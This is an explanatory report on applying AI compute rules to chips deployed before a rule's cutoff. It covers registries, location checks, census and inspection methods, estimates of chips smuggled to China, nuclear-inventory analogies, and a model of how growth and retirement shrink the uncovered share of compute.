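# Applying AI compute rules to chips that were already deployed

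## Why chips sold before a rule are harder to govern

AI compute rules are laws, licence conditions and international agreements that govern artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Most of them apply when somebody makes, sells or exports a chip. Such a rule has a cutoff date, after which newly made or newly sold chips must meet its requirements. Many chips are already running in data centers around the world by that date, and those that don't meet the requirements for new chips are called legacy chips. They compute just as well after the cutoff, but most of the usual controls work poorly on them.

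### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel. These calculations make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A cluster is a set of servers joined by a fast network so that they can work as a single system, and a data center is the building that supplies them with power and cooling. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022.

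*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, or 625 servers, therefore draws about 6.4 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The chips alone cost $200 million at $40,000 each, the top of the range that the magazine Asterisk gave in 2023. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operator gets 40 per cent of that in practice, the cluster needs about two months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than that.

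Governments care about AI chips because chips are the part of AI they can most easily see and count. According to the 2024 survey, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months over 13 years, and capability rose with it. The survey names four properties that make compute governable. Large clusters are detectable, since they need industrial buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because their holder can keep others from using them, whereas a published algorithm can spread to anyone at almost no cost. Chips' capacity is quantifiable. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In the early 2020s, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data center GPU design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

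A sale affects these properties unequally. A 6-megawatt cluster is about as easy to detect and count after delivery as it was on order. The concentration of supply no longer helps govern a chip that has left the supplier. The power to exclude users passes to the buyer, who can also unplug the chip if necessary.

### The main kinds of rule

The oldest policy tool is the export licence, a government's permission to ship a controlled item abroad. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. The US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is about 15,800 for an H100.

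A registry records who owns each chip. Asterisk noted that makers already mark chips with unique numbers that are hard to remove, so a registry could store each number with the owner's name, update the entry at every sale, and remove chips that break or are retired. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start each entry at the factory and also record declared uses and cross-border transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and suggests that data centers also register once they draw more than a megawatt, roughly the power used by 1,000 H100s.

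Location checks test whether a chip is where its owner claims. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them.

Reporting rules cover what people do with the chips. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the US order and the EU threshold both relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

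Limits on use go further and forbid certain work or customers without permission. The newest example is the remote access rule issued in November 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency. It requires a licence when covered chips serve a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

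Several of these rules would work better if the chips had built-in features to support them, so policy researchers have studied hardware-enabled mechanisms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define these as ways to advance a policy goal through functions embedded in the hardware that develops and runs AI, including network cards and switches. Location checks are one example. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two more. One is a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which limits the size of a usable cluster. The other is an "offline licence" that the chip uses up as it computes, after which it slows down or stops. Some mechanisms need new silicon, so they cannot be added to legacy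 chips. Others, O'Gara and colleagues note, may need only a change to firmware, the low-level software that controls the device, and so might work on legacy chips.

### Why the sale is the easiest point of control

A rule for chips already in use has to deal with every owner, whereas a rule for new chips can be applied where they are made. In 2023, Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make advanced AI chips, and the supply chain runs through a handful of allied countries. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which set out the case for building controls into chips, concluded that only those countries would have to coordinate for every cutting-edge chip to carry them.

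When a chip is being sold, both the buyer and the seller want the sale to go through. A government can attach conditions to the licence, and the buyer will accept many of them to get the hardware. The CNAS report proposes similar leverage over chipmakers, promising them access to export markets if they build in particular security features.

When a rule comes after chips are sold, the regulator has mainly sales records to work with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, relies on chip makers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years to check that owners have declared all their chips.

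Finally, the maker can still change a chip before it is sold. Engineers can add a security module or a tamper-resistant enclosure, and inspectors can test the result while thousands of units are in one place. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If an attacker has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, a sample of that size has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. Inspectors can sample devices the same way after delivery, but they have to find them first.

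### What a regulator loses afterwards

A government has less bargaining power over a buyer once the chips are delivered. Before delivery, it can withhold the licence until the buyer agrees to inspections. Afterwards, it must threaten a fine or refuse the next order. The remote access rule relies on future orders. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), operators that already serve the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. That threat should matter a lot to a company that is expanding, but very little to one that already has all the hardware it needs.

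Knowledge of who holds a chip goes out of date gradually and unevenly. A CNAS working paper reported in December 2024 that exporters and US officials had no reliable way of knowing who possessed AI chips after export. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. Setting up such a company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years. Most owners do not hide their chips this way. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census based on chipmakers' records would find nearly all chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in a limited number of large sites. That seems right about the total, but a disproportionate number of the chips missing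 from such a census will be ones that somebody deliberately hid.

Control features can be designed into a chip only before it is sold, and they take years to develop. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure mechanisms, and Ansari cites a further four years for them to spread widely enough. Every chip sold in the meantime becomes a legacy chip when the mandate takes effect. Some controls could still be added after sale. CNAS suggested firmware updates that would give exported chips an early form of operating licence, and Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would send back "some fraction" of older chips to be retrofitted with controls. Neither claims that a retrofit would work as well as a control built in from the start. Some chips in service are also too old to support attestation, a cryptographic proof of a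 chip's identity and the state of its firmware.

Once a chip is sold, its owner has physical access to it, and the owner may be the person the control is meant to restrain. Commercial security features generally protect against remote attackers or casual tampering. CNAS warns that manufacturers did not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. To check for tampering, a regulator must repeatedly enter the building where the chips are kept and match serial numbers to racks.

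Governments often lose jurisdiction as well. A chip in a domestic data center stays under domestic law whatever its age, but a chip abroad usually belongs to a foreign company on foreign soil, where the exporting government cannot send an inspector without consent. The United States claims continuing authority over exported chips, and its remote access rule imposes duties on companies outside the country that possess them. The extent of that authority is debatable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

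### Retroactive and forward-looking rules

New duties on owners of installed chips usually govern only what they do with the chips after the rule takes effect, even if they bought them years earlier. Owners tend to call any such duty retroactive, but a retroactive rule is one that penalises conduct that was lawful when it happened.

Suppose a data center operator outside the United States lawfully buys the cluster of 5,000 H100s, and a rule comes into force a year later. A retroactive rule might fine the operator for having bought chips without a location check, or for having rented them last spring to a customer now on a forbidden list. The operator could no longer avoid either offence. A forward-looking registry would instead give it, say, 90 days to file 5,000 serial numbers, and would punish a failure to file. A forward-looking limit on use would work like the remote access rule. Because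 the cluster has about 79 million TPP, the operator would need a new licence before giving a company headquartered in China access to more than about 15 per cent of it. It could keep serving other customers without one, and last year's rentals would stay lawful.

Forward-looking rules can still hurt chip owners. If the operator borrowed $200 million because it had a contract with that Chinese customer, a rule that stops the contract from next month does real damage, even though it doesn't punish past conduct. Some requirements are also impossible to meet with existing chips. An owner can register a chip, report on its use or turn a customer away, but it cannot add a security module to finished silicon, so a law requiring one would in practice force the owner to switch the chip off. These problems are why grandfathering, which exempts existing equipment from a new rule wholly, in part or for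 a time, is appealing.

Most published proposals are forward-looking. Aarne and Petrie, for example, would register chips made before a mandate and inspect them at random to check that the registered owner still has them and has not assembled them into a powerful undeclared cluster.

### How much is missed, for how long, and whether it matters

Anyone designing an AI compute rule first has to ask how much hardware it misses. This uncovered share is the fraction of the installed stock (all working AI chips) to which the rule's controls do not apply in practice. It counts computing capacity, in H100 equivalents (H100e), rather than the number of chips, because a thousand old chips may do less work than a hundred new ones.

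Chips sold before a rule make up a shrinking share of compute over time, as new, covered chips are added and old ones wear out or are replaced. Gomes (2026) relies on this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He concedes that a significant part of the world's compute will stay outside any hardware regime for years, but argues that a rule need only govern new compute for the ungoverned fraction to decline. He compares this to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the phase-out of leaded petrol, which both allowed transitions of several years.

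It is harder to settle whether the remaining older chips matter, and the comparison with leaded petrol helps less here. The damage from leaded petrol depended on how much of it people burned, so a smaller share of a given total meant less harm. A dangerous training run depends on whether one actor can gather enough chips in one place, and 5,000 legacy H100s make the same cluster however many new chips the rest of the world installs. CNAS observes that a given dangerous capability takes less hardware as algorithms improve, so the old cluster can do more each year. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same improvements help those with more compute, who stay ahead and can use their stronger systems for defence, so it is enough to govern the frontier as it advances. Their argument works well for a rule meant to monitor the largest training runs, but it is weak for a rule meant to keep particular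 actors from gaining a fixed capability, because a cluster far behind the frontier may still be enough for that.

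## Counting the chips already in place

A regulator needs a count of installed chips and a list of their owners to work out how much hardware a rule misses. Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they knew of no central tracking of existing chips beyond public estimates, which they described as often very uncertain. The most complete of those estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends.

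### How large the stock is

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100e. That much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for the end of 2025. The newest figure comes from the Russian technology site iXBT, which reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year") that the peak computing capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Multiplying Epoch's earlier figure of about 12 million H100e for the start of that period by this growth rate gives roughly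 31 million by mid-2026.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold mostly from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, but rarely how many chips it sold. Epoch splits the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relative, the H200), which comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

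Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 per cent above his figure for Hopper and 15 per cent below his figure for Blackwell.

Other makers disclose less, and the errors have been larger. In March 2026, after Amazon released volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2, which Amazon designs for its own data centers, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the capacity of Google's chips by 36 per cent but of their number by only 5 per cent, because it now assumed that Google had moved to faster models sooner. For most of the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends by a factor of about 1.5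 in either direction from the median. Epoch also leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract chips that have gone out of use, though it thinks subtracting them would make little difference while sales are growing so fast.

Chips that have been sold may also not be running yet. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. That leaves 4 to 8 million H100e in server factories, in transit or waiting for a building with power. A census has to include them because they work and their owners could plug them in next month. They are also the hardest chips to find from outside, because they use no electricity.

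The count also depends on the unit. H100e is based on a chip's theoretical peak 8-bit operations per second. The 4.6-fold growth iXBT reported is instead in Epoch's estimate of how many requests the chips could serve at once when running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity for running agents. A regulator worried about large-scale use of AI agents would therefore give older chips less weight than they get in H100e. Epoch warns that real performance can fall well short of its estimate. In a test on one model, the newest Blackwell system delivered about half of what the formula predicted.

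### Who owns the chips

Ownership is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. A regulator could therefore reach the owners of about 14 million H100e by contacting five companies.

The estimate for Google's and Amazon's own chips is simple, because each company was still the only owner of the chips it designed. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers, then checks whether each customer's share could plausibly fit within its total capital spending. This leaves roughly a quarter of Nvidia's capacity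 without a listed owner. Much of it probably belongs to "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips and number at least in the dozens. Some belongs to national AI projects outside the United States, ordinary companies and research laboratories.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it owned very little of that hardware and rented the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A census of owners could count nearly all of those chips without listing OpenAI. If the rule restricts how people use chips, the regulator will also need a list of who rents them.

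Locations are harder to establish than owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 per cent) to an owning company, but had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. (The paper calls these units chips, but the total matches Epoch's figure in H100 equivalents.) Epoch worked from public sources, so a regulator that can demand documents should do much better.

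### Taking a census

A count of deployed chips would naturally start with the chipmakers' sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chipmakers to name every purchaser, so that inspectors can trace a chip from one buyer to the next. According to the paper, this should give some assurance even against secret state projects, since a classified programme has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

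However, a chipmaker's sales records often don't show the final buyer. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and its reports on who ends up with the chips are partly its own estimates. A regulator would also need sales records from assemblers and distributors, and the cooperation of chipmakers in other countries. Epoch's figures for Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, rest on outside analysts' estimates, and an American agency could not order Huawei to disclose its records.

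The owners' declarations come next. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, each country reports where its data centers with AI chips are, counts the chips in them and keeps the registry up to date. Aarne and Petrie would set a fairly low size threshold at which owners must register. They argue that a registry costs little to run, and that if small clusters later turn out to be more dangerous than expected, the government will already know where they are.

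CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, shows how a regulator could test a declaration. It told investors that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase was 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI had separately calculated 1,454 watts for an H100 with its share of the server and other computing equipment, so CoreWeave's chip and power figures were consistent. CoreWeave then stopped giving chip counts and reported only power, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. From that, Epoch inferred that about 497,000 chips were running. As a further check, it estimated that such a fleet would earn $4.9 billion in rent, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. An owner that declared only half its chips would also have to understate its power and income to match.

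Customs data covers chips that cross a border. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In roughly six months of Chinese procurement records, it also found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and US prosecutors' allegation that a single scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers supports this.

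Import records are more useful when an inspector can compare them with the chips on the racks. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia then catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100e, may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it. Finding the gap required a physical count, even though the buyer was a known company and the imports were on record.

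Power use and satellite images can reveal undeclared data centers. A site with hundreds of thousands of H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, gives off a lot of heat, and needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared images and the records of companies that supply other specialised data center components.

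These signs quickly become harder to detect as sites get smaller. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones, such as a cluster of 5,000 H100s. The paper cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers in the world above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could visit one by one. A 100-kilowatt cluster looks like any of several million mid-sized commercial electricity customers. Satellite images can identify a large site as a data center but don't show what is inside, and few of the tens of thousands of existing data centers hold AI chips. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and treating the search for hidden buildings as a supplement.

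Inspection comes last because it depends on the earlier steps. Inspectors visit a declared site and look for a random sample of the serial numbers on its list. Suppose an owner declares 5,000 chips but has sold 250 of them. If inspectors check 59 randomly chosen serial numbers, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). If the owner has sold only 50, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Cameras can record the chips between visits so that an owner cannot remove them unnoticed.

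Sampling of this kind tests whether the declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because inspectors draw serial numbers from the declared list and undeclared chips are not on it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also inspect data centers for unregistered clusters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking buildings for hidden rooms. Inspectors can do both only in buildings they already know about. To find chips elsewhere, the regulator has to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and gaps in the sales records.

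### How complete a census could be

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find nearly all chips because so few companies hold most of them. They add that export control law already requires those companies to keep records. The ownership figures support their expectation. Outsiders working from press reports and company accounts can match 78 per cent of the stock to an owner, so an agency with legal powers ought to get well above 90 per cent.

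They make an exception for governments. They write that perfect coverage would be very difficult, as would proving that no secret government data center exists, particularly because a government may be able to press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records. This weakens the draft agreement's assurance that secret projects will have left a trail of purchases. That trail is poor evidence when the state controls the supplier, though it is good evidence when the chips came from a foreign one.

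Aarne and Petrie still expect a census to reduce unaccounted capacity to the level of other marginal sources, such as powerful, privately owned gaming cards, which they would leave unregistered. They judge that too few such cards exist for anyone to stockpile them for a large effort, and that a buyer who tried would attract attention. Reducing unaccounted capacity to that level may be enough for an agreement between major powers about the largest systems. But missing data center chips are a bigger problem than an equal quantity of gaming cards, because they are much easier to assemble into a cluster than cards scattered among millions of households.

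### Estimating the chips that were smuggled

The best-studied missing chips are those that went to China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e there by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and about a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

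Epoch combined two estimates of this quantity, one from each end of the trade. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Epoch collected public allegations from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity. Epoch then discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, its model includes the possibility that none did. Adjusting upward for undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

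That last step involves the most guesswork. Epoch assumes that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its report gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. For the same proven cases, a detection rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as one of 80 per cent.

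The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors look for customers fairly openly. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found a similar number. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold per year (about 200 to 12,000). It widened both ranges for parts of 2025, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e.

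Epoch combined the two models by averaging random draws from them, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrowed the range, which would be fully justified only if the models' errors were independent. The errors are partly connected, since some cases appear on both lists and much of the evidence comes from the same few investigations. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS analysts put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e. The rough agreement between these estimates and Epoch's is also weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took many of its market assumptions from the same source.

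Such numbers can be checked against how much computing a country seems to need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100e. Working separately, a colleague at ChinaTalk estimated the workloads of China's AI industry and also reached 2.8 million. But the second calculation assumes that 20 per cent of the fleet is working at any moment. The author considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would put the total between about 5.6 and 1.9 million. That range is several times as wide as Epoch's entire smuggling estimate, so the check could miss smuggling on that scale.

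### What is left after subtraction

A census ends with a subtraction. The regulator takes the capacity that makers have sold, removes chips that have failed or gone to scrap, removes what owners have declared, and investigates the remainder. Suppose the ledgers show 20 million H100e sold, owners report that 400,000 have failed, and they declare 18.8 million still in place. The remainder is 800,000. If the sales total is wrong by 5 per cent, or a million, the remainder changes as follows:

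| Millions of H100e | A million fewer sold than recorded | Records exact | A million more sold than recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 19.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Failed or scrapped | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Declared | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Remainder | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Even an error that is very small for an estimate of the total makes the remainder, after subtracting declared chips, almost meaningless. At the low end of the range, no chips are missing and owners have declared some that never existed. At the high end, 1.8 million H100e are missing, enough for 360 clusters of 5,000 H100s. A gap of one million H100e would be large enough to include all the chips smuggled to China, by Epoch's median estimate.

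Matching serial numbers avoids the need for estimates. If makers list every chip they sold and owners list every chip they have, the chips that appear only on the makers' lists are unaccounted for, and each has a last known buyer whom an investigator can visit. A 5 per cent error in Epoch's price assumptions would not affect this result, but false or incomplete reports would. An owner can claim that a chip failed when it was sold, so each failure needs evidence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners of chips with built-in controls send failed ones to a trusted facility for destruction, and the same would work for legacy chips. If a maker leaves chips off its list, matching will not reveal them.

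### The nuclear inventories of South Africa and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the early 1990s the agency had to assess the first declarations of two countries that had run secret programmes for years, checking whether each was complete as well as correct.

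South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and submitted its inventory that October. It had been enriching uranium since the 1970s, so inspectors had to check whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. The government gave them the enrichment plant's historical operating records, which let them calculate how much the plant might have produced, given the uranium that went in and the depleted uranium that came out, and compare the result with the declared stock. In 1992 the agency reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors returned, examined the dismantling records and again found the declared material consistent with what the plant could have made. The original inventory had accounted for the uranium but hadn't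 disclosed that some of it had been used in weapons.

North Korea's declaration of May 1992 failed a similar test. The country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples from surfaces inside the plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation happened. The samples indicated several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. US satellite images also pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the process. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the treaty. The agency had shown that the declaration was false, but without access to the waste it could not work out how much plutonium was missing.

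Both of those countries had made their own material, and the production records were held by the government under inspection. Chip inspectors would usually be better placed in this respect, because most countries buy their AI chips from Nvidia and an independent record of what they received exists abroad. That would not be true of Huawei's chips in China, or of an American declaration that other countries had to verify, because in both cases the government making the declaration has authority over the chip designer. Inspectors would then need the kind of access that nuclear inspectors had in South Africa, including years of production records. Physical traces would be unlikely to help much, since a chip that has spent a year in an undeclared cluster carries no residue showing when it was used.

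## How growth and retirement shrink the uncovered share

A census gives the size of the legacy stock on a single day. After the cutoff date, that stock's share of the world's AI computing capacity shrinks through dilution, as new, covered chips are added, and through retirement, as legacy chips fail or are scrapped or replaced. Dilution has been much faster than retirement in recent years, but it stays fast only while the industry keeps adding chips quickly.

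### The basic model

Suppose that every chip in use on the cutoff date is a legacy chip and that every chip sold afterwards complies with the rule. Let N be the capacity of the stock on that date. If the working stock doubles every T months, it reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t months. If a fraction s(t) of the legacy capacity still works by then, the uncovered capacity is s(t) × N. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the uncovered share:

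U(t) = s(t) × 2^(−t/T)

N cancels out, so the uncovered share follows the same path whether the rule starts with 10 million H100e or 100 million. If no chips retire, s(t) stays at 1 and only T affects the share.

Estimates of T have risen during 2026. In January, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, or doubled every seven months (90 per cent interval: six to eight). In October, it put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. The January estimate also covers 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy the H100. Both figures describe sales, but if sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too.

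In April 2025, Dean (2025) projected even slower growth in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, because each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, slightly below Epoch's later estimate of 20 million. The table shows the uncovered share at each of these growth rates and at a much slower one, assuming no chips are retired.

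| Growth of the stock | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (sales trend since 2022) | 7 months | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold a year (sales trend since 2024) | 9 months | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.25-fold a year (Dean's forecast) | 10 months | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.4-fold a year (slow case) | 24 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |

The slow case is close to what would happen if chip sales stopped growing. When a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up 60 per cent of it. If manufacturers then sold the same amount every year, legacy chips would make up 63 per cent of the stock after one year, 45 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three.

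A regulator can also use the model to calculate when the uncovered share will fall below a target. Without retirement, the share falls to 10 per cent after 3.3 × T months, where T is the stock's doubling time in months. That is 23 months if the stock doubles every seven months, 30 months if it doubles every nine, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every 24.

Epoch's growth rates count every chip ever sold, including those that have since failed, so using them for T slightly overstates the stock and understates the uncovered share. The error is minor when growth is fast. For example, if the stock doubles every nine months and a fifth of the legacy chips are gone after two years, the correct uncovered share is 13.0 per cent, while Epoch's rates give 12.6 per cent.

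The unit used to measure the legacy share makes a bigger difference. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If the whole stock grew that way, legacy chips would make up 6 per cent of computing capacity after three years but 24 per cent of all chips. The share of chips is the relevant figure for an inspector who checks serial numbers. Old chips' share of the capacity to run AI agents falls faster than their share measured in H100e. If a rule had covered all the chips added in the year to mid-2026, the growth rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* imply a legacy share of 22 per cent of agent capacity and 38 per cent of computing capacity.

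### A test on the chips of 2023

An imagined cutoff at the end of 2023 provides a check on the model. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table adds up to about 1.6 million H100e sold by then, about 6.9 million a year later and about 20 million by the end of 2025. Chips sold before the cutoff therefore fell to 23 per cent of the stock after one year and 8 per cent after two. The true shares were a little higher, because the table has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, the model predicts 30 and 9 per cent.

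A rule issued at the end of 2023 that applied only to new chips would have covered more than nine-tenths of capacity within two years. Most of the 1.6 million H100e of older capacity was probably still running by then, but it had become a small part of the total because the industry had added more than 18 million H100e.

The same thing would happen on a larger scale today. Suppose a rule starts with a stock of 30 million H100e that doubles every nine months. Two years later the world has 190 million H100e, and the uncovered share has fallen to 16 per cent. If no chips have retired, all 30 million legacy H100e are still working. Growth lowers the chance that a given piece of AI work runs on uncovered hardware, but only retirement reduces the computing that owners of legacy chips can do.

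### How long chips last

Evidence on retirement is more limited than evidence on sales. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years. In early 2025 it estimated that failures had removed about 7 per cent of capacity, or 27 per cent on pessimistic assumptions. Most chips in that stock were new. A legacy stock receives no new chips after the cutoff, so its average age keeps rising and it will eventually lose a larger fraction.

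Meta's training of its Llama model suggests that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, according to an Agence France-Presse report that SpaceDaily carried in December 2025. At that rate, 91 per cent of the legacy chips would remain after one year, 83 per cent after two, 75 per cent after three and 57 per cent after six. The rate probably overstates permanent losses, because it comes from faults that interrupted training, and technicians can return some faulty chips to service.

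Retirement at 9 per cent a year barely changes the uncovered share when growth is fast. With a nine-month doubling time, the share after three years falls from 6 per cent to 5. With a 24-month doubling time, it falls from 35 per cent to 27. Retirement therefore helps more when growth is slow and dilutes the legacy chips less, though even then it removes only a quarter of them in three years.

Chips may also wear out at a certain age instead of failing at a steady rate. In that case, fast growth before the cutoff delays retirement because it makes the legacy stock younger. When sales double every seven months, about 70 per cent of the capacity in use is less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly four years, about 90 per cent of the legacy capacity would survive the first two years after the cutoff and about 70 per cent would survive the first three. The rest would be retired during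 the fourth year.

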